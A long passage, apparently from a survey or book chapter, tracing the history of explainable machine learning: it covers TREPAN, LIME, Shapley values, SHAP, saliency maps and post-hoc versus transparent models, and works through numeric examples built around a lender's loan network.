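Their other arguments concern convenience. If the lender replaces its network with a random forest, its loan officers can keep using the same form of explanation. The lender can also use that form to compare the two models before choosing one, and it can adjust the explanation to the reader without retraining the model. The paper cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050 rules.

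One of their examples also shows a drawback of using the same form of explanation for every model. They explained how two classifiers judged the sentence "This is not bad": a simple model that weighs individual words, and a neural network that works on a numerical representation of the sentence. Both explanations were bar charts of word weights. For the network, "not" and "bad" both got positive weights, although, as the paper notes, only the combination makes the sentence positive. A reader could easily conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

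The authors acknowledge other difficulties. A very complex model may be impossible to describe as a whole, and descriptions of single predictions may contradict one another. Some laws may require an exact explanation, which a black-box method cannot provide. The authors also accept that a readable model may be the better choice when it is equally accurate, so their case is strongest where no readable model performs well enough.

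The term soon covered more than LIME's original form. That November, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, 2016) presented a system that explains single predictions with if-then rules, and called those explanations model-agnostic too.

### What a model-agnostic method still depends on

A method can work with any type of model and still depend on the kind of data. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* describes one system, PALM, as agnostic in three respects, because it works with any black box, handles any kind of data, and allows a choice of readable models for the explanation. TREPAN has only the first property, since it requires a list of features and always produces a tree.

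The features also have to mean something to the reader. TREPAN would run on a network that classifies photographs, but it would test the brightness of individual pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this by letting the explanation use different features from the model, such as words when the model uses numerical codes for them, or patches of an image when the model uses pixels. Someone still has to choose those words or patches and decide how removing one changes the model's input.

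Pomerleau and Touretzky faced this problem in 1993, when they studied a network that steered a vehicle from 960-pixel images of the road. According to Craven, they moved and rotated the road in the image, rather than varying the pixels one by one, and recorded how a hidden unit responded. Their method was model-specific, since it measured a hidden unit, but it described that unit in terms any driver would understand, which shows that a method's access to the model is separate from the readability of its explanations.

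Every method of this kind also depends on which inputs it tries. Craven tested this by changing how TREPAN obtained its cases. When TREPAN sampled every possible value with equal probability, fidelity fell considerably on three of six data sets. When it used only the training examples, fidelity also fell on three, though not the same three.

The most revealing result came from the telephone data, where TREPAN did considerably better without generated cases than with them. The features in that data depend on one another, but TREPAN mostly draws them separately, so it trained its trees partly on unrealistic telephone lines. In the same way, it might present the lender's network with an applicant who has no income and a large mortgage. TREPAN can re-estimate the feature frequencies at each node, which should capture some of these dependencies, but this made almost no difference on any of the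 six data sets.

Permutation importance and partial dependence share a weakness. Both change one feature while leaving the others as they were, which may produce combinations of values that were not in the network's training data. The network's output for these combinations is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that the results of model-agnostic methods can vary with the sample they use.

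Finally, whoever uses TREPAN must be able to run the model many times. A full tree with 31 tests and 32 leaves has 63 nodes, and a minimum of 10,000 cases at each node requires more than half a million queries. A lender that owns its network can easily run that many, but they may be unaffordable if a vendor charges for each decision. TREPAN also needs examples to estimate how common each input value is. These examples don't need to be labeled with the right answers, so the lender could use its own applications even if the vendor kept the training data secret.

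### The case for looking inside the model

Fidelity on a sample does not guarantee fidelity on other inputs. Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone who meets four conditions, each true of one applicant in ten and independent of the others. Only one applicant in 10,000 meets all four. A random sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such applicant, and even if it contains one or two, TREPAN is unlikely to build a test around them. The resulting tree could agree with the network on 99.99 per cent of applications and still omit the rule. Validity interval analysis can sometimes prove that a network has no such rule.

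*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) also warns that model-agnostic explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the model reaches its decisions. This matters most to an engineer who has to repair the model, as was true of the reconstructed explanations of expert systems. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it is easier to build a user's corrections into a model whose workings can be inspected.

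Craven listed TREPAN's neglect of the model's internal structure among the things to improve. He suggested inspecting a network's weights and layout for useful combinations of features, which TREPAN could then use in its tests. He was thinking particularly of knowledge-based networks such as KBANN's, in which some units may keep the meanings that an expert gave them. TREPAN ignores those units. For these networks, he thought the best approach might be a hybrid that combines unit-by-unit analysis with black-box methods.

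## Local and global, two words that changed their meaning

Both "local" and "global" have changed their meaning. Craven called the unit-by-unit analysis of networks "local", but the word now refers to explanations of single predictions. Researchers could already explain single predictions of trained models by the mid-1990s, but they mostly called such explanations "contextual" or "individual". "Local" became the usual word only after LIME appeared in 2016.

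### What the words meant in 1996

In his 1996 thesis, Craven distinguishes two ways of extracting rules from a network with hidden layers. Global rules describe the output directly in terms of the inputs. Each local rule describes one hidden or output unit in terms of the units that feed into it. His example is a network with five inputs and three hidden units, h1 to h3. Its local rules are:

- h1 is on if x1 and x2 are yes.
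- h2 is on if x2, x3 and x4 are yes.
- h3 is on if x5 is yes.
- The output is true if h1, h2 or h3 is on.

Substituting the first three rules into the last one gives the global rules. The output is true if x1 and x2 are both yes, if x2, x3 and x4 are all yes, or if x5 is yes. The local set differs only in keeping the hidden units as intermediate steps. Both sets cover all 32 possible inputs, so both are global explanations in current terms.

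In Craven's thesis, "local" and "global" indicate which part of the network a rule describes, whereas now they indicate how many cases an explanation covers. One of his global rules can therefore serve as a local explanation in the current sense. For example, if x5 is yes and the other inputs are no, the rule "if x5 is yes, the output is true" explains that one result.

The thesis also uses "local" in other ways. A local basis function is a hidden unit that responds only to inputs in a small region, such as applicants with an income near 30,000 and debts near 5,000. Each unit translates directly into one rule, with a range for income and a range for debt, so the extraction program need not search. "Local" here refers to a region of the input space, which is close to the current sense, but it describes the network rather than the explanation. Craven nevertheless lists extracting these rules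 among the local methods, because each rule describes one unit.

He also writes that sensitivity analysis, which measures how an output responds when an input changes, gives only "local descriptions" of a network. By "local" he means incomplete. One of his examples is Goh's curve, which averages a feature's effect over all the training examples and would now count as global.

Craven comes closest to the current sense of "local" when he remarks that TREPAN can describe learned models "in localized regions of their instance spaces". The user would hold some features constant and let TREPAN vary the rest. For instance, the lender could fix "missed payment" at yes and get a tree that covers only applicants who have missed a payment. Craven suggested this for models too complicated to describe as a whole, but in all his experiments he described whole models. He did not discuss fixing nearly all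 of an applicant's forty answers, which would shrink the region to that applicant and a few near neighbours.

| Expression in the thesis | What "local" refers to | Nearest current class |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules | One hidden or output unit | Part of a global explanation |
| Local basis function | A small region of the input space | A kind of model, not an explanation |
| Local description | One aspect of the network | Local or global, depending on the method |
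| Description of a localized region | Inputs that share some values | Between local and global |

### One decision or the whole network

A year later, Tickle and colleagues drew today's distinction between local and global explanation without using either word. They contrasted a network's "specific decision/result" with "the totality of knowledge embedded therein". They added that techniques had multiplied, particularly those for extracting this embedded knowledge as sets of rules.

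Schwalbe and Finzel use "local" and "global" for this distinction, as do Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*. Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, of which 46 offered local explanations and four global ones. They had deliberately looked for work that justifies predictions, so local explanations made up a larger share of their sample than of the wider field.

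### Importance in context

Kary Främling presented one of the early methods for explaining single cases in April 1996, at a workshop in Brighton on extracting rules from trained neural networks. Andrews and Diederich, who helped create the 1995 taxonomy, edited the proceedings.

Främling had proposed the idea a year earlier for decision-support systems, which help people weigh several criteria. His method gives two numbers for each input. Both depend on the context, meaning the present values of all the other inputs:

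importance = (highest − lowest output as this input varies) ÷ (highest − lowest output the model can give)

utility = (present output − lowest output as this input varies) ÷ (highest − lowest output as this input varies)

Craven's other five-input example, the single unit with three rules, shows how this works. Its total is 6 × x1 + 4 × x2 + 4 × x3 + 0 × x4 − 4 × x5 − 9, and the output is true when the total is above zero. If x1, x2 and x3 are yes and x4 and x5 are no, written (1,1,1,0,0), the total is 5.

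If we treat the total as the output, it ranges from −13 to 5 over all inputs, a span of 18. Changing x1 to no lowers it from 5 to −1, a span of 6, so x1 has an importance of 6/18, or 0.33. x2, x3 and x5 each have an importance of 4/18, or 0.22, and x4 has an importance of zero. The four inputs that matter all have a utility of 1, because each already has its best value.

Now suppose x5 is yes, which lowers the total to 1. Its importance is still 0.22, but its utility is 0, because "yes" is its worst value. A method that gives only one number per input has to combine importance and utility. Främling (2020), in *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI*, later presented contextual importance and utility through decision theory. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, argued that the two numbers allow more expressive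 explanations than a single measure of influence.

The method needs only to run the original model and does not train a surrogate. In current terms, it is post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. Främling called it "contextual".

The earliest paper found to use "local" wording for the explanation of one prediction is *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005). Its system supported each prediction by showing the user a similar past case. Which past case is most similar depends on which features matter. If a large debt decided a loan application, the lender should show an earlier applicant with a similar debt, even if their ages differ.

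The system first ranks the features by their importance to the prediction being explained, producing what Nugent and Cunningham call "locally derived feature ranking information". It then uses that ranking to adjust its search for past cases. The user sees a real case, which may be more convincing than a list of weights.

### Changing one input or several

In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko measured what each feature contributes to a prediction by treating its value as unknown:

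contribution = prediction for the case − average prediction when the feature's value is unknown

Most models cannot accept an unknown value, so the method tries every possible value of the feature and weights the results by how common each value is. The paper's title contains the word "individual".

If yes and no are equally common, x1 contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the five-input unit's output for (1,1,1,0,0), where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The other four inputs contribute nothing, although three of them matter. Changing each input in turn shows why.

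| Change to (1,1,1,0,0) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | True |
| x1 to no | −1 | False |
| x2 to no | 1 | True |
| x3 to no | 1 | True |
| x4 to yes | 5 | True |
| x5 to yes | 1 | True |

All three of the unit's rules apply to this case. Each requires x1 to be yes and a different pair of these three conditions: x2 is yes, x3 is yes, x5 is no. If x2 changes to no, two of the rules no longer apply, but the third still guarantees a true output. Only x1 appears in every rule, so it is the only input that can change the output by itself.

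Testing one input at a time therefore gives the same result for x2, which matters, as for x4, which never does. Changing two inputs together reveals the difference. Changing any two of x2, x3 and x5 brings the total down to −3 and makes the output false, but changing x4 along with any one of them does not.

In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), David Martens and Foster Provost explained a document's class by a set of words whose removal changes the class, when removing only some of them would not. In the five-input case, where changing an input's value takes the place of removing a word, this method gives four explanations: x1; x2 and x3; x2 and x5; x3 and x5. An applicant could use such a list directly, because making the changes in any one entry would reverse the decision.

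Finding the sets can be difficult. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested a similar but simpler procedure, which removes the most influential word, then the next, until the predicted class changes. It did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted words. With trees, removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction, so the procedure had no basis for choosing which word to remove first.

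### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko addressed the same difficulty in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications Using Game Theory* (2010). They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and some starting point.

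The five-input unit's output is false for the reference input (0,0,0,0,1). We change this input to (1,1,1,0,0) one value at a time and give the credit to the input whose change makes the output true. In the order x2, x1, x5, x3, for example, the total rises from −13 to −9, then to −3, then to 1, so x5 gets the credit. Since the order is arbitrary, the Shapley value averages the credit over all orders.

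The value of x4 is the same in both inputs, so it never gets any credit. The other four can change in 24 orders. The output becomes true as soon as x1 and two of the other three have changed, which leads to these shares:

- x1 gets the credit whenever it comes third or last, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. Its Shapley value is 1/2.
- x2 gets the credit only when it comes third, after x1 and one of the other two. This happens in 4 orders, so its value is 1/6. The same is true of x3 and x5.

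The values add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. For n features, the general formula is:

value of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take their values from the case and the rest take theirs from the reference. |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

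Shapley values are nonzero for x2, x3 and x5 because they account for every combination of changes. However, a value of 1/6 for x2 does not mean that changing x2 will affect the decision. In this case it won't, so an applicant who read the number that way would be misled.

The values also depend on the starting point. If the reference is (0,0,0,0,0), x5 is already no, so it gets no credit. x1's share rises to 2/3, and x2 and x3 still get 1/6 each. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared the case with the average output over possible inputs instead of a single reference. If all 32 inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.25. Of the remaining 0.75, x1 gets about 0.41 and x2, x3 and x5 get about 0.11 each.

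Calculating the values exactly requires considering every possible set of features, which is impractical for a model with forty features, like the lender's. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the values from a random sample.

### Sensitivity and saliency maps

Sensitivity analysis was common well before these methods. Craven wrote that the main difficulty in a network with many inputs is choosing where to measure the output's response and in which directions to move the inputs. Someone explaining a single prediction can measure at the input that produced it.

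The usual measure is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. David Baehrens and colleagues used it in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2010) to show which features most affect the probability of a class at a given point. If a classifier provided no gradient, they fitted a smooth approximation to its predictions and used the gradient of the approximation.

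If we replace the five-input unit's hard threshold with a smooth logistic curve, the output becomes a probability p, and the gradient for each input is its weight multiplied by p × (1 − p). For (1,1,1,0,0), the total is 5 and p is 0.993. The gradient is 0.040 for x1, 0.027 for x2 and x3, zero for x4 and −0.027 for x5. It is nonzero for x2, x3 and x5, which flipping one input at a time missed, because it measures small changes in the probability even when the decision stays the same.

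The slopes are tiny, however. If x5 is yes, the total is 1, p is 0.73, and every non-zero slope is about 30 times as large, although the weights are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues object that gradients are hard to interpret because they get closer to zero as the prediction gets more confident. They also point out that the method of Baehrens and colleagues fits one approximation to the whole model, which may be inaccurate near any particular case.

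A neural network's gradients can be calculated directly, without approximation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman calculated the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of a photograph. They displayed the sizes of these gradients as an image, called a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change to a pixel would affect the score most. Using the score before it is converted to a probability avoids most of the shrinking of gradients that confident predictions cause.

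The same paper also describes how to generate an artificial image that the network scores highly for a class, such as "dog". A saliency map depends on one photograph, while the artificial image shows what the network responds to for the class in general. This is much the same as today's distinction between local and global explanations.

Saliency maps are model-specific because the calculation uses the network's weights. They are also easy to compute, and Danilevsky and colleagues note that most deep-learning software can calculate the slopes for any layer with a single command. They relate the technique to older work on sensitivity. They also describe an alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back through the layers to divide the output among the features.

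A bright region of a saliency map may not contain the object that the network recognised. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change in brightness, and covering the region entirely might have a quite different effect. Like any test that changes an input only slightly, a gradient can also miss evidence when other parts of the picture support the same answer.

### How LIME explains one prediction

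LIME learns a small surrogate model for each prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". Even a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave almost like a weighted sum close to one input, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight.

Suppose a model classifies a product review as positive. LIME explains the prediction in five steps:

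1. **Choose readable parts.** It lists the words in the review or, for a photograph, patches of similar pixels.
2. **Sample.** It removes a random number of randomly chosen words, or turns patches grey, and runs the model on the result. It repeats this thousands of times.
3. **Weight by proximity.** It gives each altered review z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original review x.
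4. **Select.** It picks at most K words, using a form of regression (the lasso) that reduces the weights of less useful words to zero.
5. **Fit.** It calculates weights for the chosen words, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the model's outputs on the samples near the original.

The proximity weight and the quantity to minimise are:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

loss = sum over all samples of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

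Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered review, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output for the list of words that remain. The width σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. In its general form, LIME minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity, so the surrogate could also be a small tree. With a limit of K words, the penalty is zero up to K and infinite beyond it. Researchers call the result a sparse linear model because it is a short weighted sum.

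The five-input unit shows how much the width matters. Starting from (1,1,1,0,0), we try all 32 combinations of kept and changed inputs. We multiply each sample's weight by a fixed factor for every changed input, then fit a weighted sum with a constant to the true-or-false outputs.

| Factor per changed input | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2, x3 and x5 | Weight of x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all samples count equally) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
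| 1/9 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |

With a very narrow neighbourhood, the samples with a single change dominate, and LIME gives almost all the weight to x1. With a wide neighbourhood, combinations of changes count for more, and x2, x3 and x5 also get noticeable weight. The two explanations describe the model at different distances from the case, so neither is wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention two other limits. The chosen parts may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". The model may also be far from linear even near the case, although LIME can estimate and report how well the surrogate fits the samples. On a laptop, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds, while a prediction by Inception, a large image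 network from Google, took about ten minutes to explain.

### From single cases to a global picture

One explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and few users have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure which selects a few explanations that together cover the most important features.

The procedure first explains every case in a collection. For text, it scores each word by adding up the sizes of its weights across all the explanations and taking the square root. It then builds the selection one case at a time, always choosing the case whose explanation adds the highest total score from words not yet covered. If two reviews have almost the same explanation, the second adds little and will probably be skipped. The total score covered is at least 63 per cent of the best possible score for a selection of that size.

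A set of explanations of individual decisions is global in a weaker sense than one of TREPAN's trees, which gives an answer for every input. Ten explanations of loan decisions can show that the network relies heavily on income, but not how it treats an applicant unlike any of the ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an explanation faithful near one case may not be faithful elsewhere. They also write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this holds only if global fidelity is perfect. A tree that misses a rare rule can be wrong about everyone the rule covers, which is a strong reason to explain those people's cases separately.

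### Whether LIME's explanations helped people

Before testing LIME on people, Ribeiro and colleagues checked it against models they could inspect directly. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any case, and measured how many of those features LIME's explanations recovered. The average was over 90 per cent. The test suits LIME quite well because its explanations could also contain ten features. It therefore doesn't establish how faithful LIME is to a model that uses hundreds.

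In their main experiment with people, they asked participants which of two classifiers would work better in practice. Both sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was trained on the original messages, which contained misleading clues. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". The second was trained on messages from which the experimenters had removed many such words by hand.

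| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual test messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new web pages about religion | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at the usual test would choose the wrong classifier. The experimenters recruited participants online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw how both classifiers had judged six documents, with up to six important words for each. The experiment compared LIME with the word-removal procedure, and submodular pick with a random choice of documents, using 100 people for each combination.

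People were good at identifying the better classifier under all four combinations of explanation method and document selection. They did better with LIME than with word removal, and much better when submodular pick chose the documents. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the influential words, whatever method finds them, and from seeing a varied set of documents.

In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning improved the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. They worked in three rounds that averaged 3.6 minutes each. With submodular pick, they removed about 200 words in all, and the retrained classifiers did better on the new web pages.

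In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

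| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the same students answered both times and there was no comparison group. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. The fault was also easy to see once LIME highlighted it, because people know that snow is not part of a wolf. Someone looking at an unfamiliar medical image would have much less knowledge with which to judge the highlighted area.

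### SHAP

In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They pointed out that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction as a sum of one amount per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions they set for such sums. One condition, "local accuracy", requires the amounts and a base value to add up to the model's prediction. Kernel SHAP, their version of LIME, keeps the regression but reweights the samples so that it produces the Shapley values. For (1,1,1,0,0) with the reference (0,0,0,0,1), it gives 1/2 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2, x3 and x5, as before. The new weights are highest for samples that share almost all or almost none of the case's values, so a sample close to the reference counts as much as one close to the case. SHAP is therefore local in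 that it explains one prediction, but it does not describe how the model behaves near that input.

### The objection that LIME is unstable

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same application and the same network can produce different weights. If income and debt have similar weights, the lender might tell an applicant on Monday that income mattered most and on Tuesday that debt did. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola raised the related problem that two nearly identical inputs with nearly the same prediction may receive very different explanations.

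Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by proximity. Weighting limits the influence of distant samples, but the noise also depends on the number of samples. Taking a hundred times as many samples reduces the random error to about a tenth but requires a hundred times as many runs of the model. The lender can check whether it has enough samples by running LIME several times and comparing the results. Reusing the same random numbers would make the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

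Similar inputs sometimes need different explanations. The five-input unit gives a true output for both (1,1,1,0,0) and (1,1,0,0,0), which differ only in x3. In the first case, x1 is the only input that can reverse the output by itself. In the second, x1, x2 or x5 can, because there is no longer a spare condition. The same explanation for both cases would be wrong about at least one of them. Instability is a fault when an explanation changes more than the model's behaviour does, and the lender can test for this by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

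However, taking more samples does not show which width to use. The weights for the five-input unit came from all 32 possible samples, so they contain no random error, yet the weight of x2 still ranged from 0.25 to 0.02 depending on the width. Two analysts who chose different widths could run LIME carefully on the same application and disagree about whether savings mattered.

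## Explaining a trained model or building a readable one

LIME, SHAP and TREPAN all explain a model that has already been trained. A lender that wants reasons for its decisions could instead train a model that its loan officers can read. In the late 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* described both extracting rules from a trained network and learning a simple network in the first place. These correspond roughly to today's post-hoc explanations and transparent models.

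### Learning a simple network directly

Their example of a simple network comes from the boosting-based perceptron algorithm (BBP), which Craven developed with Jeffrey Jackson. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers, so each input has a single weight and always pushes the decision in the same direction. A sparse perceptron uses only some of the inputs.

BBP adds one input at a time. Each input is a yes-or-no test that votes +1 or −1:

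1. Give all the training examples equal weight.
2. Choose the test whose votes correlate most strongly with the correct answers, counting each example by its weight.
3. Calculate the test's error ε, the weighted share of examples it gets wrong, and multiply its vote by ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε).
4. Multiply the weight of every example the test got right by ε ÷ (1 − ε), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
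5. Repeat from step 2 until the perceptron makes no training errors or reaches a size limit.

Suppose the lender has 100 past applications, and a steady income predicts the right answer for 80 of them. The error is 0.2, so its vote counts for ln 4, or 1.39. The weight of those 80 applications is cut to a quarter, so the other 20 now have half of the total weight, and the next test must do well on them. If BBP then adds savings with an error of 0.25 and "no missed payment" with an error of 0.35, their votes count for 1.10 and 0.62. No vote outweighs the other two together, so the perceptron approves anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions.

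This is a form of boosting, which combines predictors that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. In his thesis, Craven used a version that could also test pairs of features. It halved a pair's correlation, so that BBP would usually prefer single features. He compared it with ordinary networks and with C4.5 trees on several problems, including three from molecular biology:

| Problem | BBP accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Weights in BBP | Weights in network |
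|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding regions | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.9% | 172 | 9,300 |
| Promoters | 92.7% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 41 | 2,267 |
| Splice junctions | 94.6% | 95.4% | 94.5% | 189 | 2,934 |

BBP roughly matched the networks with a small fraction of their weights. Craven measured only the size of the resulting perceptrons, so it is less certain that people could read them. A biologist might understand a perceptron with 41 weights, but the splice-junction perceptrons had 189, about 43 of them for pairs of features.

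Craven asks why anyone should use rule extraction if a method like BBP works. He answers that networks with hidden layers will surely be more accurate on some problems, and that TREPAN can also describe other opaque models. BBP was also limited to classification and to features with a fixed set of values. The later dispute over black boxes is mainly about his first answer, that the harder-to-read model will sometimes predict better.

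### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this", but authors use the term variously for explanations produced after the decision, after training, or by a procedure other than the one that made the decision. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, defines post-hoc interpretability as analysis after the model has been fitted. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects to explanations "constructed after the fact by a separate mechanism", which combines timing with the use of another procedure.

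| Explanation | After the decision? | After training? | By a separate procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's replayed rules | Yes, after the step they explain | No training took place | No |
| REX's reconstructed argument | Yes | No training took place | Yes |
| TREPAN's extracted tree | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| The path through a transparent tree | Yes | Yes | No |

To explain a conclusion, MYCIN showed the rules it had used to reach it, while REX drew on separate knowledge. A lender could extract a TREPAN tree from its model before the next person applies, so the tree can exist before the decision it explains.

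The most useful of the three meanings of "post-hoc" is explanation by a separate procedure, because such a procedure can be wrong about the model. The other two depend only on timing, so they also cover a loan officer reading out the path through a transparent tree. That explanation comes after both training and the decision, but it cannot misstate the tree's reasoning.

Explanation procedures vary in how separate they are from the model they explain. A saliency map uses the network's own weights to calculate how much the output changes with each pixel, although the network does not do this calculation when it classifies a photograph. REX can construct its argument using only the expert system's conclusion and the data.

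### Training a network so that rules are easier to extract

Some researchers changed how they trained networks so that they could extract rules more easily afterwards. Craven's own method, MofN-SWS, uses soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton had introduced in 1992 to improve accuracy. Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n method needs weights that fall into groups, so Craven gave each unit five bell curves. During training, each curve pulls nearby weights towards its centre, while the curves themselves move and change width. The procedure minimises

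cost = λ × error − the sum, over all weights, of log(likelihood of the weight under the curves)

where λ sets how much accuracy on the training data counts against neat grouping.

Soft weight-sharing brought only a small benefit. On the NETtalk pronunciation data, the extracted rules had 616 conditions with it and 725 without it, and were about 83 per cent accurate either way. Another table in the thesis lists 662 conditions for what appears to be the soft weight-sharing case, which would make the benefit even smaller. On the promoter data, soft weight-sharing made essentially no difference. This surprised Craven, because Towell had reported that the m-of-n method did not produce small, accurate rule sets from ordinary networks.

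Blasig's 1994 method, which Craven also describes, constrains the weights more strictly, pushing each one towards −6, 0 or 6 and each constant towards an odd multiple of 3. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 6, and a constant of −9. Two yes answers give 12 − 9 = 3 and one gives 6 − 9 = −3, so the unit is on when at least two inputs are yes. A constant of −3 would require only one yes, and a constant of −15 all three.

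The total of such a unit is always at least 3 or at most −3. On the usual logistic curve, a total of 3 gives an activation of 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05, so treating the unit as simply on or off introduces little error. Each unit then translates directly into one rule.

Setiono and Liu (1995) instead removed as many weights as they could and pushed the rest towards zero. They grouped each hidden unit's activations on the training data, replaced them with a few fixed levels, and retrained the network to compensate. According to Craven, this method produced concise rules for networks with few hidden units, but might miss some of the rules that describe a unit.

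All these methods are post-hoc in the sense of "after training", because they still extract the rules from a finished network. It is harder to decide whether the rules are a separate account. If training succeeds, Blasig's rules restate the network almost exactly, just as the lender's small tree restates its three-feature unit. The network is then close to transparent, and extraction mostly changes the notation. But the MofN-SWS rules remained an approximation, disagreeing with their networks in roughly one case in ten, so adapting the training does not by itself make a network transparent.

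Craven objects to special training because it probably changes a network's inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some models over others. An ordinary network may be the best learner for a problem because of its bias. In that case, a researcher who switches to a specially trained network has "dodged the issue" of how to understand the better one. The objection applies to BBP and to Craven's own MofN-SWS.

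The lender can test how much this matters by training both kinds of network and comparing their accuracy on new applications. If the special network is just as accurate, the lender loses nothing by using it. But if the lender bought a finished network from a vendor, it cannot change how the network was trained, so it needs a method that works on the existing network.

### Lipton's division and the word "ante-hoc"

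Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is the earliest source found that uses "post-hoc" for explanations of trained models. He probably did not coin the term, because he mentions other papers that investigate "so-called post-hoc interpretations". He complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He proposed two broad meanings: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what other information users can get from it.

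Lipton describes transparency at three levels:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves, for example whether training always reaches the same solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear formula with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent, but nobody could work through it by hand. A short formula may be hard to interpret if its inputs are complicated combinations of the original data. Even a familiar input can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also accounts for old age and weak immunity.

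He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree.

He lists explanations in words, visualisations, local explanations such as LIME's, and explanations by example under post-hoc interpretability. He describes a system by Krening and colleagues that trains one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words. The second model learns from human players' explanations, so its account may be plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions. REX's reconstructed arguments carry the same risk.

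Another of Lipton's post-hoc examples is a recommender system that McAuley and Leskovec trained together with a model of the words in product reviews. They linked the two so that the recommender's internal factors would correspond to topics. The example does not fit "after training", because the means of explaining the recommender took shape during training. Lipton says his division is "not absolute", since some post-hoc methods try to show what a model's parameters do, which he counts as a question of transparency.

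Later papers drew a different line between explaining a trained model and building a readable one. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) describes the purpose of post-hoc explanation as revealing the importance of parameters. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) places global interpretability under transparency and local interpretability under post-hoc methods. This division leaves no place for TREPAN's tree, which describes the whole model but comes from a separate procedure.

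Some authors call the counterpart of post-hoc explanation "ante-hoc", meaning that the designer builds readability into the model from the start. The word presents the contrast as one of timing, so it fits "post-hoc" in the sense of "after training" but not in its other two meanings. Other names avoid this problem, such as "interpretable models", which Biran and Cotton used in 2017 and *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) equates with Lipton's transparent models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) uses "glassbox" for a class that includes linear regression and decision trees.

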